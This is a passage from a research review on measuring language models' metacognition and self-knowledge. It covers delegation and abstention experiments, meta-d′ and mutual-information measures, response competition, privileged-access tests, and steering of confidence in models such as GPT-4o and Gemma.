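This ratio corrects for task performance, which limits how well anyone can judge their own answers. Someone who performs at chance on a two-choice task is right only by luck, so they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, however good their self-knowledge. The AUC and simple correlations lack this correction, although *The future of metacognition research* points out that correlations have the advantage of working for any task.

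Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, adapted the method to language models. They had models answer two-choice questions and give their confidence, then calculated how much ability an ideally self-aware model would need to produce the same pattern. They measured metacognition as the gap between that ability and the model's actual ability. Stronger models such as GPT-4 did better on this measure, and the results agreed with models' performance on a separate task where they could abstain.

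Meta-d′ doesn't fit Ackerman's questions, which have either four options or none. Cacioli applied it to open-ended questions but later dropped it. Open-ended questions have no two-way decision from which to calculate d′, so he had derived both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. This forced the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1 whatever the model did. The small remaining differences between models reflected the shape of their confidence distributions, not their efficiency.

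Even on suitable tasks, the ratio has problems. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the ratio for language models but notes that recent work has challenged its independence from bias and task performance. The rating scale can also matter. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applied meta-d′ to models' stated confidence on different scales, and according to Cacioli, more than 78% of its ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. In people, the ratio is not very stable. Rahnev found that scores from different days agreed at only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day.

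Cacioli replaced the ratio with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct}; \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The measure divides mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, by the entropy of correctness. It works with any number of options. On one set of trivia questions, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across the four models. Models with higher values gained more accuracy when the less confident half of their answers was dropped, from 17 points for the lowest model to 26 for the highest.

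In a delegation test, the experimenter could calculate this share for both the confidence proxy and the choice. Dividing the choice's share by the proxy's estimates how much of the information in the model's confidence reaches its decisions. With an AUC of 0.75 and the earlier assumptions, the shares would be at most about 0.10 for the choice and 0.15 for the proxy. Even a model that made the best possible use of its confidence would therefore score only two thirds, because a yes-or-no choice discards the degrees of confidence. Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, so Cacioli also calculated the value with confidence shuffled at random across questions and subtracted it from the original estimate.

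An efficiency score doesn't identify the cause of a loss. Fleming and Lau point out that meta-d′ falls in the same way whether a person's confidence is noisy or their threshold for calling themselves confident drifts from trial to trial. Similarly, a language model may delegate erratically because its confidence signal changes or because it applies a different threshold each time. Repeating the confidence measurement under the game's prompt would help to separate these causes.

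### What a null result leaves open

A coefficient near zero is weak evidence against self-knowledge if the test was unlikely to detect it. At an AUC of 0.60, a model that uses its signal perfectly reaches a coefficient of 0.14. If a model reaches half of that, 0.07, the test would need about 1,600 questions to give a significant result 80% of the time, but Ackerman's sets have about 500. The controls can also remove part of a real effect.

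A null result is much more informative if the AUC is high, the model delegates about half of the questions, its answers are stable, its entropy varies and the confidence interval is narrow. It then suggests that the model did not use the measured confidence in that game beyond what the controls already captured. It still doesn't show that the model has no signal, because the model may have failed to turn its uncertainty into a choice. Wording can also matter a great deal. Kumaran and colleagues got Gemma 3 27B to abstain far more often by paraphrasing the instructions.

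Models can also contain information about their confidence that they don't express when asked. The models that Yax and colleagues trained learned to estimate their accuracy well, although their stated confidence had been almost unrelated to their accuracy before training. The training may have created some of that information, but a model's failure to report its confidence is a poor guide to what it could learn to report.

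## Whether a positive coefficient shows introspection

If a coefficient stays positive under good controls, the measured features of the questions don't fully explain the link between the model's choices and its earlier uncertainty. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than an accurate confidence rating. In the Delegate Game, the model has to express uncertainty with an arbitrary letter, T, so it can't succeed by repeating phrases about doubt from its training text. Both proprietary and open-weight models succeed. They also do about as well on obscure facts as on science questions, although developers are unlikely to have taught them which obscure facts they know.

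Ackerman admits that he can't be certain he removed every surface cue, and that some models may have learned in training which types of question they are bad at. Even perfect controls for surface cues would not rule out other explanations.

### Response competition

In the standard game with multiple-choice questions, the model chooses among five tokens, the four answers and T. At temperature 0, it picks the one with the highest score. Suppose T scores 2.5 on every question. On one question the answers score 4, 1, 0 and 0, and on another they score 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. Without T, the entropies are 0.51 and 1.94 bits. With T, the model answers the first question and delegates the second. It delegates the question with higher entropy even though T's score contains no information about its confidence.

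Controls for surface cues can't remove this effect, because the scores of the answer tokens depend on what the model knows as well as on how the question looks. The effect is also consistent with models delegating more to a better teammate, since the teammate's good record could raise T's score by the same amount on every question.

Psychologists call this response competition. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, lists it among four possible explanations for an animal that declines difficult trials. Each has a rough counterpart in language models:

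| Explanation | In an animal | In a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental cues | It has learned that certain stimuli bring few rewards | It delegates topics or formats that look hard |
| Behavioural cues | It notices its own hesitation | It picks up on doubts in its written reasoning |
| Response competition | No test response is strong, so it declines by default | No answer token is strong, so T wins |
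| Introspection | It detects its own uncertainty | It uses an internal confidence signal |

Of the four explanations, only introspection requires information that the animal alone has. According to Hampton's analysis, the 1995 dolphin experiment could not rule out any of them. Tones close to 2,100 Hz had brought the dolphin fewer rewards, it wavered when it heard them, and neither of the two main responses was strong enough to stop it from choosing the third.

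The usual way to rule out response competition is to separate the two responses in time. In an experiment Hampton published in 2001, monkeys saw an image to remember. After a delay, but before the test images appeared, they could accept or decline a memory test on some trials and had to take it on others. No test response could compete with declining, because the monkeys had not yet seen the test images. They were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take, and they declined most of the time when there had been no image to remember.

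Offering the choice after the test also removes the competition, but an animal could then base its choice on how long it took to respond, and a language model could reread its answer. Subias and colleagues describe another approach, which is to offer a more attractive reward. This should strengthen the urge to respond at once, so an animal driven by response competition should check for further information less often. Apes and macaques did not check less often.

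Ackerman's decision-only game resembles the monkey experiment. The model sees the question and outputs a single token that means either "answer" or "delegate". If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and answers it. In this version, the entropy-based coefficients fell but generally stayed positive.

This is a good reply to the simplest form of the objection, because a constant score for T can't produce the correlation when the answers are not among the replies the model has been told to choose from. But the coefficients are lower, and it is unclear how much of the original effect came from competition.

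A subtler form of the objection still applies to the decision-only game. The question is in the prompt, so the model can begin working out an answer before it produces its decision. A strong candidate answer might then make the model more likely to produce the "answer" token without any process that evaluates how strong the candidate is. Hampton raises a similar concern about an animal study in which the subjects chose before the final test. He doubts that they truly chose in advance, because they could already see the test items.

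But for that to happen, the strength of a candidate answer has to influence a token unrelated to the answer's content, and in the direction that the instructions specify. The model would then be using information about its own state, which is enough for introspection in the weak sense. The objection therefore casts doubt only on introspection in the strong sense, which requires a separate monitoring process.

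An experimenter could get closer to the monkey experiment by controlling what the model knows. For example, they could train a model on texts that mention 400 invented people equally often but give the birthplaces of only 200. If the model then delegated more birthplace questions about the other 200, neither the wording of the questions nor the familiarity of the names could easily explain the difference.

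### Privileged access

A different objection is that an outsider might judge the model's chances just as well. Hampton illustrates this with two questions put to a psychologist. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, and the colleague can't do that for her. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the friend can judge about as well as she can.

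Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), an AI system introspects only if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. Song and colleagues were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which uses a "lightweight" definition that requires only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help to cause the description. They object that this definition would count a person as introspecting if they woke up, read a thermometer that someone else had used on them, and concluded that they had a fever.

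To show that the difference matters in practice, they asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

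This result has little bearing on confidence. Software applies the temperature to the model's output scores after the network has computed them, so the network has no internal state from which to read the temperature. Confidence is different because the network computes the answer scores itself.

The cost condition is also hard to apply to the Delegate Game. Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can ask it a question once and calculate the entropy, which takes no more computation than the model's own decision. If this counts as a third party's method, a model could almost never have privileged access to its confidence. A more useful rule would limit the third party to reading the same prompt, for example with another model of similar size.

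*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested whether the answers of 21 open-weight models matched their own probabilities. It measured each model's preference between sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, and did so in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The other was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of an almost identical model.

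Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, and it was about as high between copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

Near-identical models matter for this comparison because a model resembles itself more than any other model, so its reports will tend to fit its own behaviour best even without introspection. This weakens some of the positive evidence. In *Looking Inward*, models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, but the other models could differ from them in many ways. The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them. *A Positive Case for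 Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in different families did, even when those models were stronger. Explanations from near-identical models might have closed some of that gap.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting its own correctness. This comparison is not very informative, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly and always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same.

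Their other results suggest more clearly that much of what makes a model likely to be right is common to many models. When the two models also saw the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the records of eight models also predicted those models' correctness better than predictors trained on one model each, by an average of 0.041 in AUC.

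Probes on the models' activations show a small exception for facts. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations had an advantage on factual questions that only one of two models answered correctly. This advantage was almost absent in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew in the later layers, reaching up to 0.08 AUC at the best layer. This fits the idea that the signal comes from retrieving facts that one model has memorised and the other has not. If models used this signal when delegating, their coefficients would probably be higher on factual questions than on reasoning questions. Ackerman found no significant difference, although his sample was small.

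*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Most of that evidence concerns reports or predictions of correctness, so it bears more on the correctness-based coefficient than on the entropy-based one. An outsider who can predict whether a model is right might still be unable to predict how confident it is or which questions it will delegate.

*A swap test for delegation.* An experimenter could apply the near-identical comparison directly to the choices. Take two closely related models, A and B, give both the baseline test, and see whether A's choices follow A's entropy more closely than B's. Suppose A's choices correlate at 0.40 with its own entropy and 0.35 with B's, and the two entropies correlate at 0.70. After controlling for B's entropy, the partial correlation with A's own entropy is

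$$\frac{0.40 - 0.70 \times 0.35}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.70^2)(1 - 0.35^2)}} \approx 0.23$$

The same calculation for B's entropy, controlling for A's, gives 0.11. The difference between these two values is the evidence for privileged access. If A's choices had correlated at 0.40 with both entropies, each partial correlation would have been 0.18. A's entropy would still have had a positive coefficient, but it would have been no larger than B's.

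### First-order and second-order processes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that passing the swap test would not show that a model introspects in the strong sense. They base this partly on experiments and partly on an argument about what behaviour can reveal.

One of their experiments concerns a method that others had used as evidence of introspection. A researcher chooses a direction in a model's activation space, measures how far each sentence in a set lies along it, and divides the sentences into two groups by that measure. The researcher then gives the model some labeled sentences and asks it to label new ones. Since the labels come from the model's own activations, success might suggest that the model can monitor those activations.

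Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do as well using only the input embeddings, which represent the text before the model's layers process it. In a related test, the labels described how strongly a model held to a memorised fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own labels correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as France and Rome, was right 57% of the time.

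The researchers also tried to remove the meaning from the task. In one version, the direction separated descriptions of ethical and unethical acts, so a model could succeed by judging the acts. They shuffled the ethical labels before computing the direction, which left a real direction in activation space with no obvious meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

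*What carries over to the Delegate Game.* These experiments were not choice tasks. Their models learned from labelled examples, so they could pick up any pattern in the text that matched the labels. The standard Delegate Game avoids this weakness because it gives the model no labels showing which of its own 50 answers were right. The version with marked answers did have this weakness.

The partial correlation also removes what the measured cues can predict, which the original label experiments did not do. Still, the classifiers' success is a good reason to include text embeddings among the controls.

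*The argument from mechanism.* The rest of the case against strong introspection applies fully to delegation. Singh and colleagues write $t$ for the text, $h(t)$ for the model's hidden states and $y$ for the label. They say a test of privileged access needs a low $I(t; y)$, the information the text carries about the label, and a high $I(h(t); y)$, the information the hidden states carry about it. Taken literally, this is impossible when the label is calculated from the hidden states of a fixed model. The text determines the hidden states and the hidden states determine the label, so both quantities equal the entropy of the label. The condition makes sense only for an observer with limited resources, such as a classifier without the model's parameters. The limit on computation in Song and colleagues' definition serves a similar purpose.

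Even when a test meets this condition, the model may only be doing what it does on any other task. A model that classifies a film review as positive also bases its output on its hidden states, but people don't usually call that introspection. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, a computation that takes another of the system's own computations as its input. A first-order process uses the evidence for an answer directly. If weak evidence for every option makes the "delegate" token more likely, the coefficient will be positive without any second-order process.

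A first-order account predicts a high entropy-based coefficient, because the choice follows the evidence for the answer. If a model delegated questions on which its entropy is low but its answer is wrong, that would suggest more than a first-order process. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) explains that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, because the same signal determines both its answer and its confidence.

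An experimenter can look for this by calculating the correctness-based coefficient with entropy as an additional control. Suppose confidence correlates at 0.43 with being right and 0.50 with choosing to answer, and being right correlates at 0.30 with choosing to answer. The partial correlation between being right and choosing to answer is then

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.43 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.43^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} \approx 0.11$$

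A coefficient that stays positive after controlling for entropy would suggest that the choice draws on information about correctness that entropy doesn't capture. It would not prove that a second-order process exists, because entropy is a noisy measure of the evidence, and controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the evidence's effect.

There are some hints of such extra information. Kumaran and colleagues found that two measures of a model's confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and that a single first-order signal did not seem to explain its abstentions. They consider this consistent with a second-order signal but not proof of one. In Kumaran's later study, probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered predicted with an AUC of 0.94 whether it would later withhold the answer, but with an AUC of only 0.66 whether the answer was right. The model had apparently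 formed something close to a decision by then. A second-order process could produce this difference, but so could a first-order tendency to commit to an answer.

Research on animals faces the same limit. Subias and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of telling an animal that is uncertain from one that knows it is uncertain. An anxious animal, for example, may decline a test without being aware of what it doesn't know. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites better evidence from experiments that switched off parts of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys. The animals' judgments of their own performance changed in accuracy while the performance itself did not, which suggests that performing a task and judging that performance are separate processes. But the judging process might still be automatic and learned through simple reinforcement.

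For language models, Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of the same kind, such as an intervention inside the network that disrupts a model's judgement of its answers without changing the answers. A coefficient calculated from choices can't provide such evidence, however high it is.

### What the weaker sense is worth

People use "introspection" for abilities that need quite different evidence:

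| Ability | What it requires | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible delegation | The model tends to hand over questions it would get wrong | A positive correlation between correctness and answering, even without controls |
| Introspection in the weak sense | The model uses information about its own state that it can't simply read off the question | A positive coefficient with good controls, and evidence that the state affects the choice |
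| Privileged access | The information is more reliable than an outsider could obtain at equal or lower cost | A comparison with outside models, preferably near-identical ones |
| Introspection in the strong sense | A separate process monitors the one that produces the answer | Experiments inside the network |

Ackerman's best results support the weak sense of introspection well. They don't prove it, because the controls are imperfect and a correlation can't show that the model's uncertainty caused its choices. He did not run a swap test with near-identical models, so his results don't establish privileged access, and they provide almost no evidence about the strong sense.

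Some philosophers hold that people, too, learn about their own minds largely by inference, using the same methods they use to judge other people. Singh and colleagues consider this kind of self-knowledge a comparatively easy standard to meet. An occasional correct judgement is easy, but models often fail to judge themselves correctly, as several that Ackerman tested did when they delegated numeric questions they were good at.

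Human judgements of confidence may also depend on outside cues. Subias and colleagues therefore question whether researchers should always rule out metacognition when an animal uses such cues. If a test discounted a language model's confidence judgements for relying on them, people might fail it too.

For many practical purposes, the source of a model's self-knowledge doesn't matter. A hospital that wants a model to pass difficult cases to a doctor cares mainly whether it passes on the right ones. The source matters more if developers hope to use self-knowledge in place of outside checks. Song and colleagues point out that self-monitoring based on public information is no better in practice than an external evaluator.

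The source also matters when the questions change. A model's knowledge of which topics it does badly on won't help it with a subject it has never been tested on, but a confidence signal could still help it delegate sensibly there if the signal remained informative. Hampton recommends a similar check for animals, in which the experimenter changes the stimuli and sees whether the animal still declines the difficult trials without relearning which ones they are.

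## Changing confidence directly and scoring the decisions

A positive coefficient means that a model's choices follow its earlier confidence, but an unmeasured factor could be driving both. To test whether confidence causes the choices, an experimenter has to change the confidence and see whether the choices change too. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the choices are good, so the experimenter has to score them.

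Kumaran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a model's confidence causes it to answer or abstain. Their study, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, has four phases. The first two resemble Ackerman's baseline test and choice phase. In the third, they altered a model's activations, and in the fourth, they told models the minimum confidence required to answer.

### Abstention in GPT-4o

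GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers divided the model's scores by 4.1 before the softmax step so that the probabilities matched its accuracy, then used the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. They chose 4.1 using another 1,000 questions, on which the confidence had an AUC of 0.90. On the experiment's questions the AUC was only 0.75, the top of the range Ackerman found for his models.

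In the second phase, a fifth option let the model abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the model to choose 5 if none was clearly correct. Abstaining therefore meant something closer to "none of these looks right" than to "I don't know".

Baseline confidence was by far the best predictor of these abstentions. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, and ten more points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

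Dividing the scores made a large difference to this result. The researchers measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors are useless. The controls alone gave 0.044. Adding the rescaled confidence raised this to 0.153, but adding the raw probabilities instead raised it only to 0.063. Raw probabilities from a tuned model cluster near 1, and dividing the scores spreads them out. With more than two options, dividing can also change which of two questions the model appears more confident about. An experimenter who gets a weak coefficient from raw probabilities should try rescaled ones before concluding much from it.

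### Steering Gemma 3 27B

For the third phase, the researchers needed a model whose activations they could alter, so they used Gemma 3 27B. Their method was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer while the model processes a prompt. They built the vector as follows:

1. They gave Gemma a separate set of questions with the option to abstain, and kept the trials on which it chose the correct answer.
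2. For each of these trials they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
3. They picked 25 trials with large margins and 25 with small ones, and averaged the activations at the end of the prompt within each group.
4. The difference between the two averages was the high-confidence vector. The same vector with its sign reversed was the low-confidence one.

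They then added one or the other, scaled to 1.5% to 6% of the activations' usual size, while Gemma worked through 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. The effect was largest at layer 31, halfway through the network. Opposite vectors had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model is an unlikely explanation.

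The researchers also asked whether the steering changed Gemma's confidence or the rule by which Gemma turns confidence into a choice. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the measured routes by which it could have happened. The first route, the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, accounted for 67.1% of the effect. The second, the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence, accounted for 26.2%. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first figure to about 71%.

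### What the steering vector may contain

The margin is the weak point because the high-margin and low-margin trials differ both in confidence and in how close Gemma was to abstaining. In the high-margin trials, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-margin trials, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The vector may therefore encode the choice itself. The same procedure could have produced a vector that only pushed Gemma towards option 5.

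The researchers' fourth phase gives a reason to take this seriously. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence with the abstention option present, it correlated with abstention at −0.91. The threshold they had told the model to use then correlated with abstention at only 0.11. With confidence from the first phase, the correlations were −0.69 and 0.63. They concluded that confidence measured with the option present already reflects the decision. But the steering vector comes from activations recorded with that option present. (They chose this deliberately, since steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from.)

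The mediation analysis doesn't settle the matter, because it measures confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Before steering, these averaged 0.37 and 0.25 for Gemma. Suppose a vector only multiplies the odds of abstaining (option 5) over each answer by 2.7. The best answer then falls to 0.26 and abstaining rises to 0.47. This would count as a large loss of confidence (−0.33), even though the probabilities of the four answers relative to each other haven't changed. At temperature 0 the model abstains whenever option 5 has the highest probability, so this mediator is nearly the choice itself, measured on a continuous scale.

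After steering, the experimenter could rescale the probabilities of the four answers to add up to one and check whether their entropy has changed. Or they could build the steering vector from the first phase, in which the model cannot abstain.

Kumaran's later study partly addresses this problem. In Gemma 4 31B, he found the direction in the activations that corresponds to stated confidence, removed the part it shares with the direction for token probabilities, and steered along what was left. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. This direction is not derived from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it avoids the most obvious form of the problem. However, stated confidence may itself reflect a readiness to commit to an answer. If so, the direction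 could still represent the decision more than the evidence behind it.

Steering shows that something inside the network, well before the output, controls whether the model abstains. It is plausibly confidence, but these experiments don't prove that.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted each model to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to pass the question to an "oracle". They varied the threshold from 0% to 100%, which changed the decision rule without manipulating the model's confidence.

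The threshold and GPT-4o's first-phase confidence had almost equal effects on how often it abstained, and difficulty had hardly any. But GPT-4o did not combine the threshold and its confidence as instructed. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident should start to abstain when the threshold passes 80%. GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. The figure was 54% for Gemma 3 27B, 67% for Qwen 80B and 76% for DeepSeek.

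One possible reason is that the prompt described the oracle as knowing all the correct answers, and there was no penalty for consulting it. If the model was maximizing its number of correct answers, this setup would have favored consulting the oracle more often than the instructions allowed.

### Stated confidence as a second predictor

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. These ratings predicted correctness poorly. GPT-4o's had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, compared with 0.75 for its rescaled token probabilities. Yet GPT-4o's ratings predicted its later abstentions almost as well as the probabilities did (a pseudo-R² of 0.148 against 0.153, controls included), and the two together predicted them better than either alone (0.215). The ratings contributed independently to the prediction in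 all four models, and in Gemma they predicted abstention better than the probabilities did.

The researchers suggest that models evaluate their answers in a way that the token probabilities do not capture. Alternatively, ratings and abstentions may both respond to how hard a question looks. The study controlled for ten components of the question embeddings, but these accounted for only 23% of the variation, so visible signs of difficulty could still have a large effect on both.

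Gemma's activations from the first phase, recorded just before the model gave its answer, predicted later abstentions well even after the researchers had accounted for both kinds of confidence (AUC 0.77). Nobody yet knows what extra information they contain, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge of whether the answer is right. A probe for correctness reached only 0.59 on the same activations, and the part of its output that the two confidence measures did not explain predicted abstention at chance level (0.51).

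### One sentence of confidence or doubt

An experimenter can also intervene by editing a model's written reasoning. Saxena and Upadhyay let a model reason about a problem until it was about to finish, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any consistent difference in tool use must come from that sentence.

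The experiment covered nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, with 1,000 problems from each of two question-answering tasks. In all 18 combinations of model and task, doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

To judge whether the changes were sensible, the researchers had each model attempt the problems without a tool. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed, or switched to answering on one it had solved. Typically, 42% of changes were well targeted. Even randomly placed changes would usually have been wrong, because most of the changes (72%) were towards the tool and the models could solve most of the problems unaided. The researchers therefore compared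 the models with random changes, which the models beat by a median of only two points.

The models whose choices changed most score low on this measure partly because of how it is calculated. A model that always obeys the sentence changes its choice on every problem where it can, so it has no selection to make and its advantage over random changes must be zero. A discriminating model would obey only when the sentence was right about it. Qwen3-4B came closest to this on one of the tasks, with a difference of only 14 points in tool use but an advantage of 18.8 points over random changes. On the same task, Gemma4-E2B was 7.9 points worse than random.

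The models had some information about which problems they would fail. In 17 of the 18 combinations, when no sentence was inserted, they called the tool more often on problems they would have failed than on problems they would have solved. The median gap was 5.6 points. They made little use of this information when deciding whether to believe the inserted sentence.

This result also limits what we can infer from a successful intervention. The inserted sentence strongly affects the model's choice even though it is unrelated to the model's actual state. Sentences meant to be neutral sometimes had a large effect too. On one task, "This is the answer I arrived at" cut Qwen3-32B's tool calls by 31 points. A large effect therefore shows that the model's choices respond to this kind of signal, but not that the model normally produces an accurate one.

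### The right questions and the right number

To delegate well, a model must hand over the right questions and the right number of them. The Matthews correlation mostly measures whether it chooses the right questions. The invented model in the worked example got 200 of 400 questions right in the baseline test. In the game, it answered 210 questions, including 130 it had got right, and delegated the other 190, for a correlation of 0.25. Suppose its answers stay the same in the game and its teammate is equally accurate on all questions.

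| Teammate's accuracy | Better of the two alone | 190 questions delegated at random | The model's actual choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50% | 40.50% | 46.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.00% | 56.25% |
| 70% | 70% | 59.50% | 65.75% |

The model's choices and correlation are the same in all three rows, and the model beats random delegation by 6.25 points in each. But it beats the better player only in the middle row, because delegating about half the questions makes sense only if the teammate is about as good as the model.

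The gain over random delegation follows directly from the raw correlation $r$ between being right and choosing to answer:

$$\text{gain} = r\, s_{\text{right}}\, s_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{answer}}$ are the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no variables. Neither can exceed 0.5, so the gain is at most $r/4$. A correlation of 0.3 adds at most 7.5 percentage points, and delegating too many or too few questions can easily lose more than that.

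This helps to explain why, in Ackerman's experiments, only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than both the model and its teammate. The team's gain of 8.6 points on SimpleQA is surprisingly large, because it would need a raw correlation of at least 0.34 and the highest in his second report was 0.32. Chance may have added to the gain, or some of Sonnet's answers may have improved between the baseline test and the game.

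Ackerman writes that to beat that mark, a model needs a well-calibrated confidence signal that stays the same across contexts, the ability to override misleading cues and answering bias, and an accurate idea of how good its teammate is. A failure in any of these can cancel the benefit of the others. Team accuracy also doesn't control for surface cues, so a model could score well just by delegating the topics it is known to be bad at.

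### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

Team accuracy depends on luck as well as judgement, since a sensible choice can turn out badly. You and colleagues avoided this by including conditions in which asking for help could never pay. A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or from an expert, but consulting the expert cost a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. If $z$ is the model's confidence, $a$ the expert's accuracy, $c$ the fee and $w$ the waiting cost, the model should ask for help only when

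$$z < a - c - w$$

A model that is 70% confident that the answer is Jupiter can answer or consult an expert who is right 95% of the time. If asking and waiting each deduct 0.1 points, the model should ask, because its expected score is 0.75 from asking and 0.70 from answering. If waiting deducts 0.2 points instead, the expected score from asking falls to 0.65 and the model should answer.

At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model should always answer by itself, whatever its confidence, because its own wrong answer earns zero while a correct answer from the expert earns at most −0.5 points. All seven models still asked for help, in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases depending on the model.

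Across all the conditions, the models' requests for the expert followed their confidence, but around the wrong threshold. With a waiting cost of 0.1 points, for example, Qwen3-32B consulted the expert on 83.9% of the questions in its most confident tenth, while the scoring rule would have justified doing so on at most 4.9% of that tenth for any of the models.

Adding a small penalty for waiting often made the models' decisions worse. When the penalty rose from zero to 0.1 points, four of the models asked for help 12 to 14 percentage points more often. The prompt's wording may partly explain this. In a version with no deductions, five of the seven models asked more often when the prompt merely added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds.

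All seven models are fairly small (32 billion parameters at most), and they answered without reasoning first. The researchers also chose models that sometimes, but not always, asked for help when there was no penalty for asking. They therefore ran a simpler version on 46 models from nine developers, some of them much larger. At the highest penalty, 28 of these clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half.

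Part of the problem is that the models combine the numbers poorly. All seven nearly always identified the larger of two numbers. But when the prompt gave them their own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, on a task where always asking or always answering would score 50%. When the prompt gave the two expected scores already calculated, they chose correctly in 83.4% to 99.7% of cases. The improvement did not carry over to real questions. In three models, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the original version of the task.

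### Knowing and acting

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, looked for a similar gap in how much effort models put into a problem. Nine models rated their chance of success before solving each of 100 problems, and rated their answer afterwards. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but the length of the models' reasoning had no consistent relationship with them. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, whereas several open-weight models wrote more.

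This is weaker evidence of a failure to act than the title suggests. Low confidence isn't always a reason to think longer, because a model that has no idea how to solve a problem may do better by stopping. The second rating also comes after the reasoning, so a long chain of reasoning could have raised the confidence instead of resulting from it.

Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the two ratings to decide, in place of the model, whether to accept an answer or have the model try again. A separate step chose among the attempts. On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 48.3% to 56.9% and the average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7%.

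It is less clear how much of the gain came from the confidence ratings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, one attempt per question scored 44.0%, the full system scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random the same number of times scored 45.7%. With so few questions, the 1.3-point difference between the full system and random retries could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all the checks for discrimination and calibration, so other models might gain less.

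You et al. tried training the models and overruling them. Fine-tuning three models on the scoring rule cut their average loss per question, measured against the choice with the best expected score, by 59% to 87%. But when given three sets of terms with the same expected score from consulting, the trained models made the same choice in all three less often than before. Some of this inconsistency may come from taking the terms into account at all, since a model that always consults is perfectly consistent.

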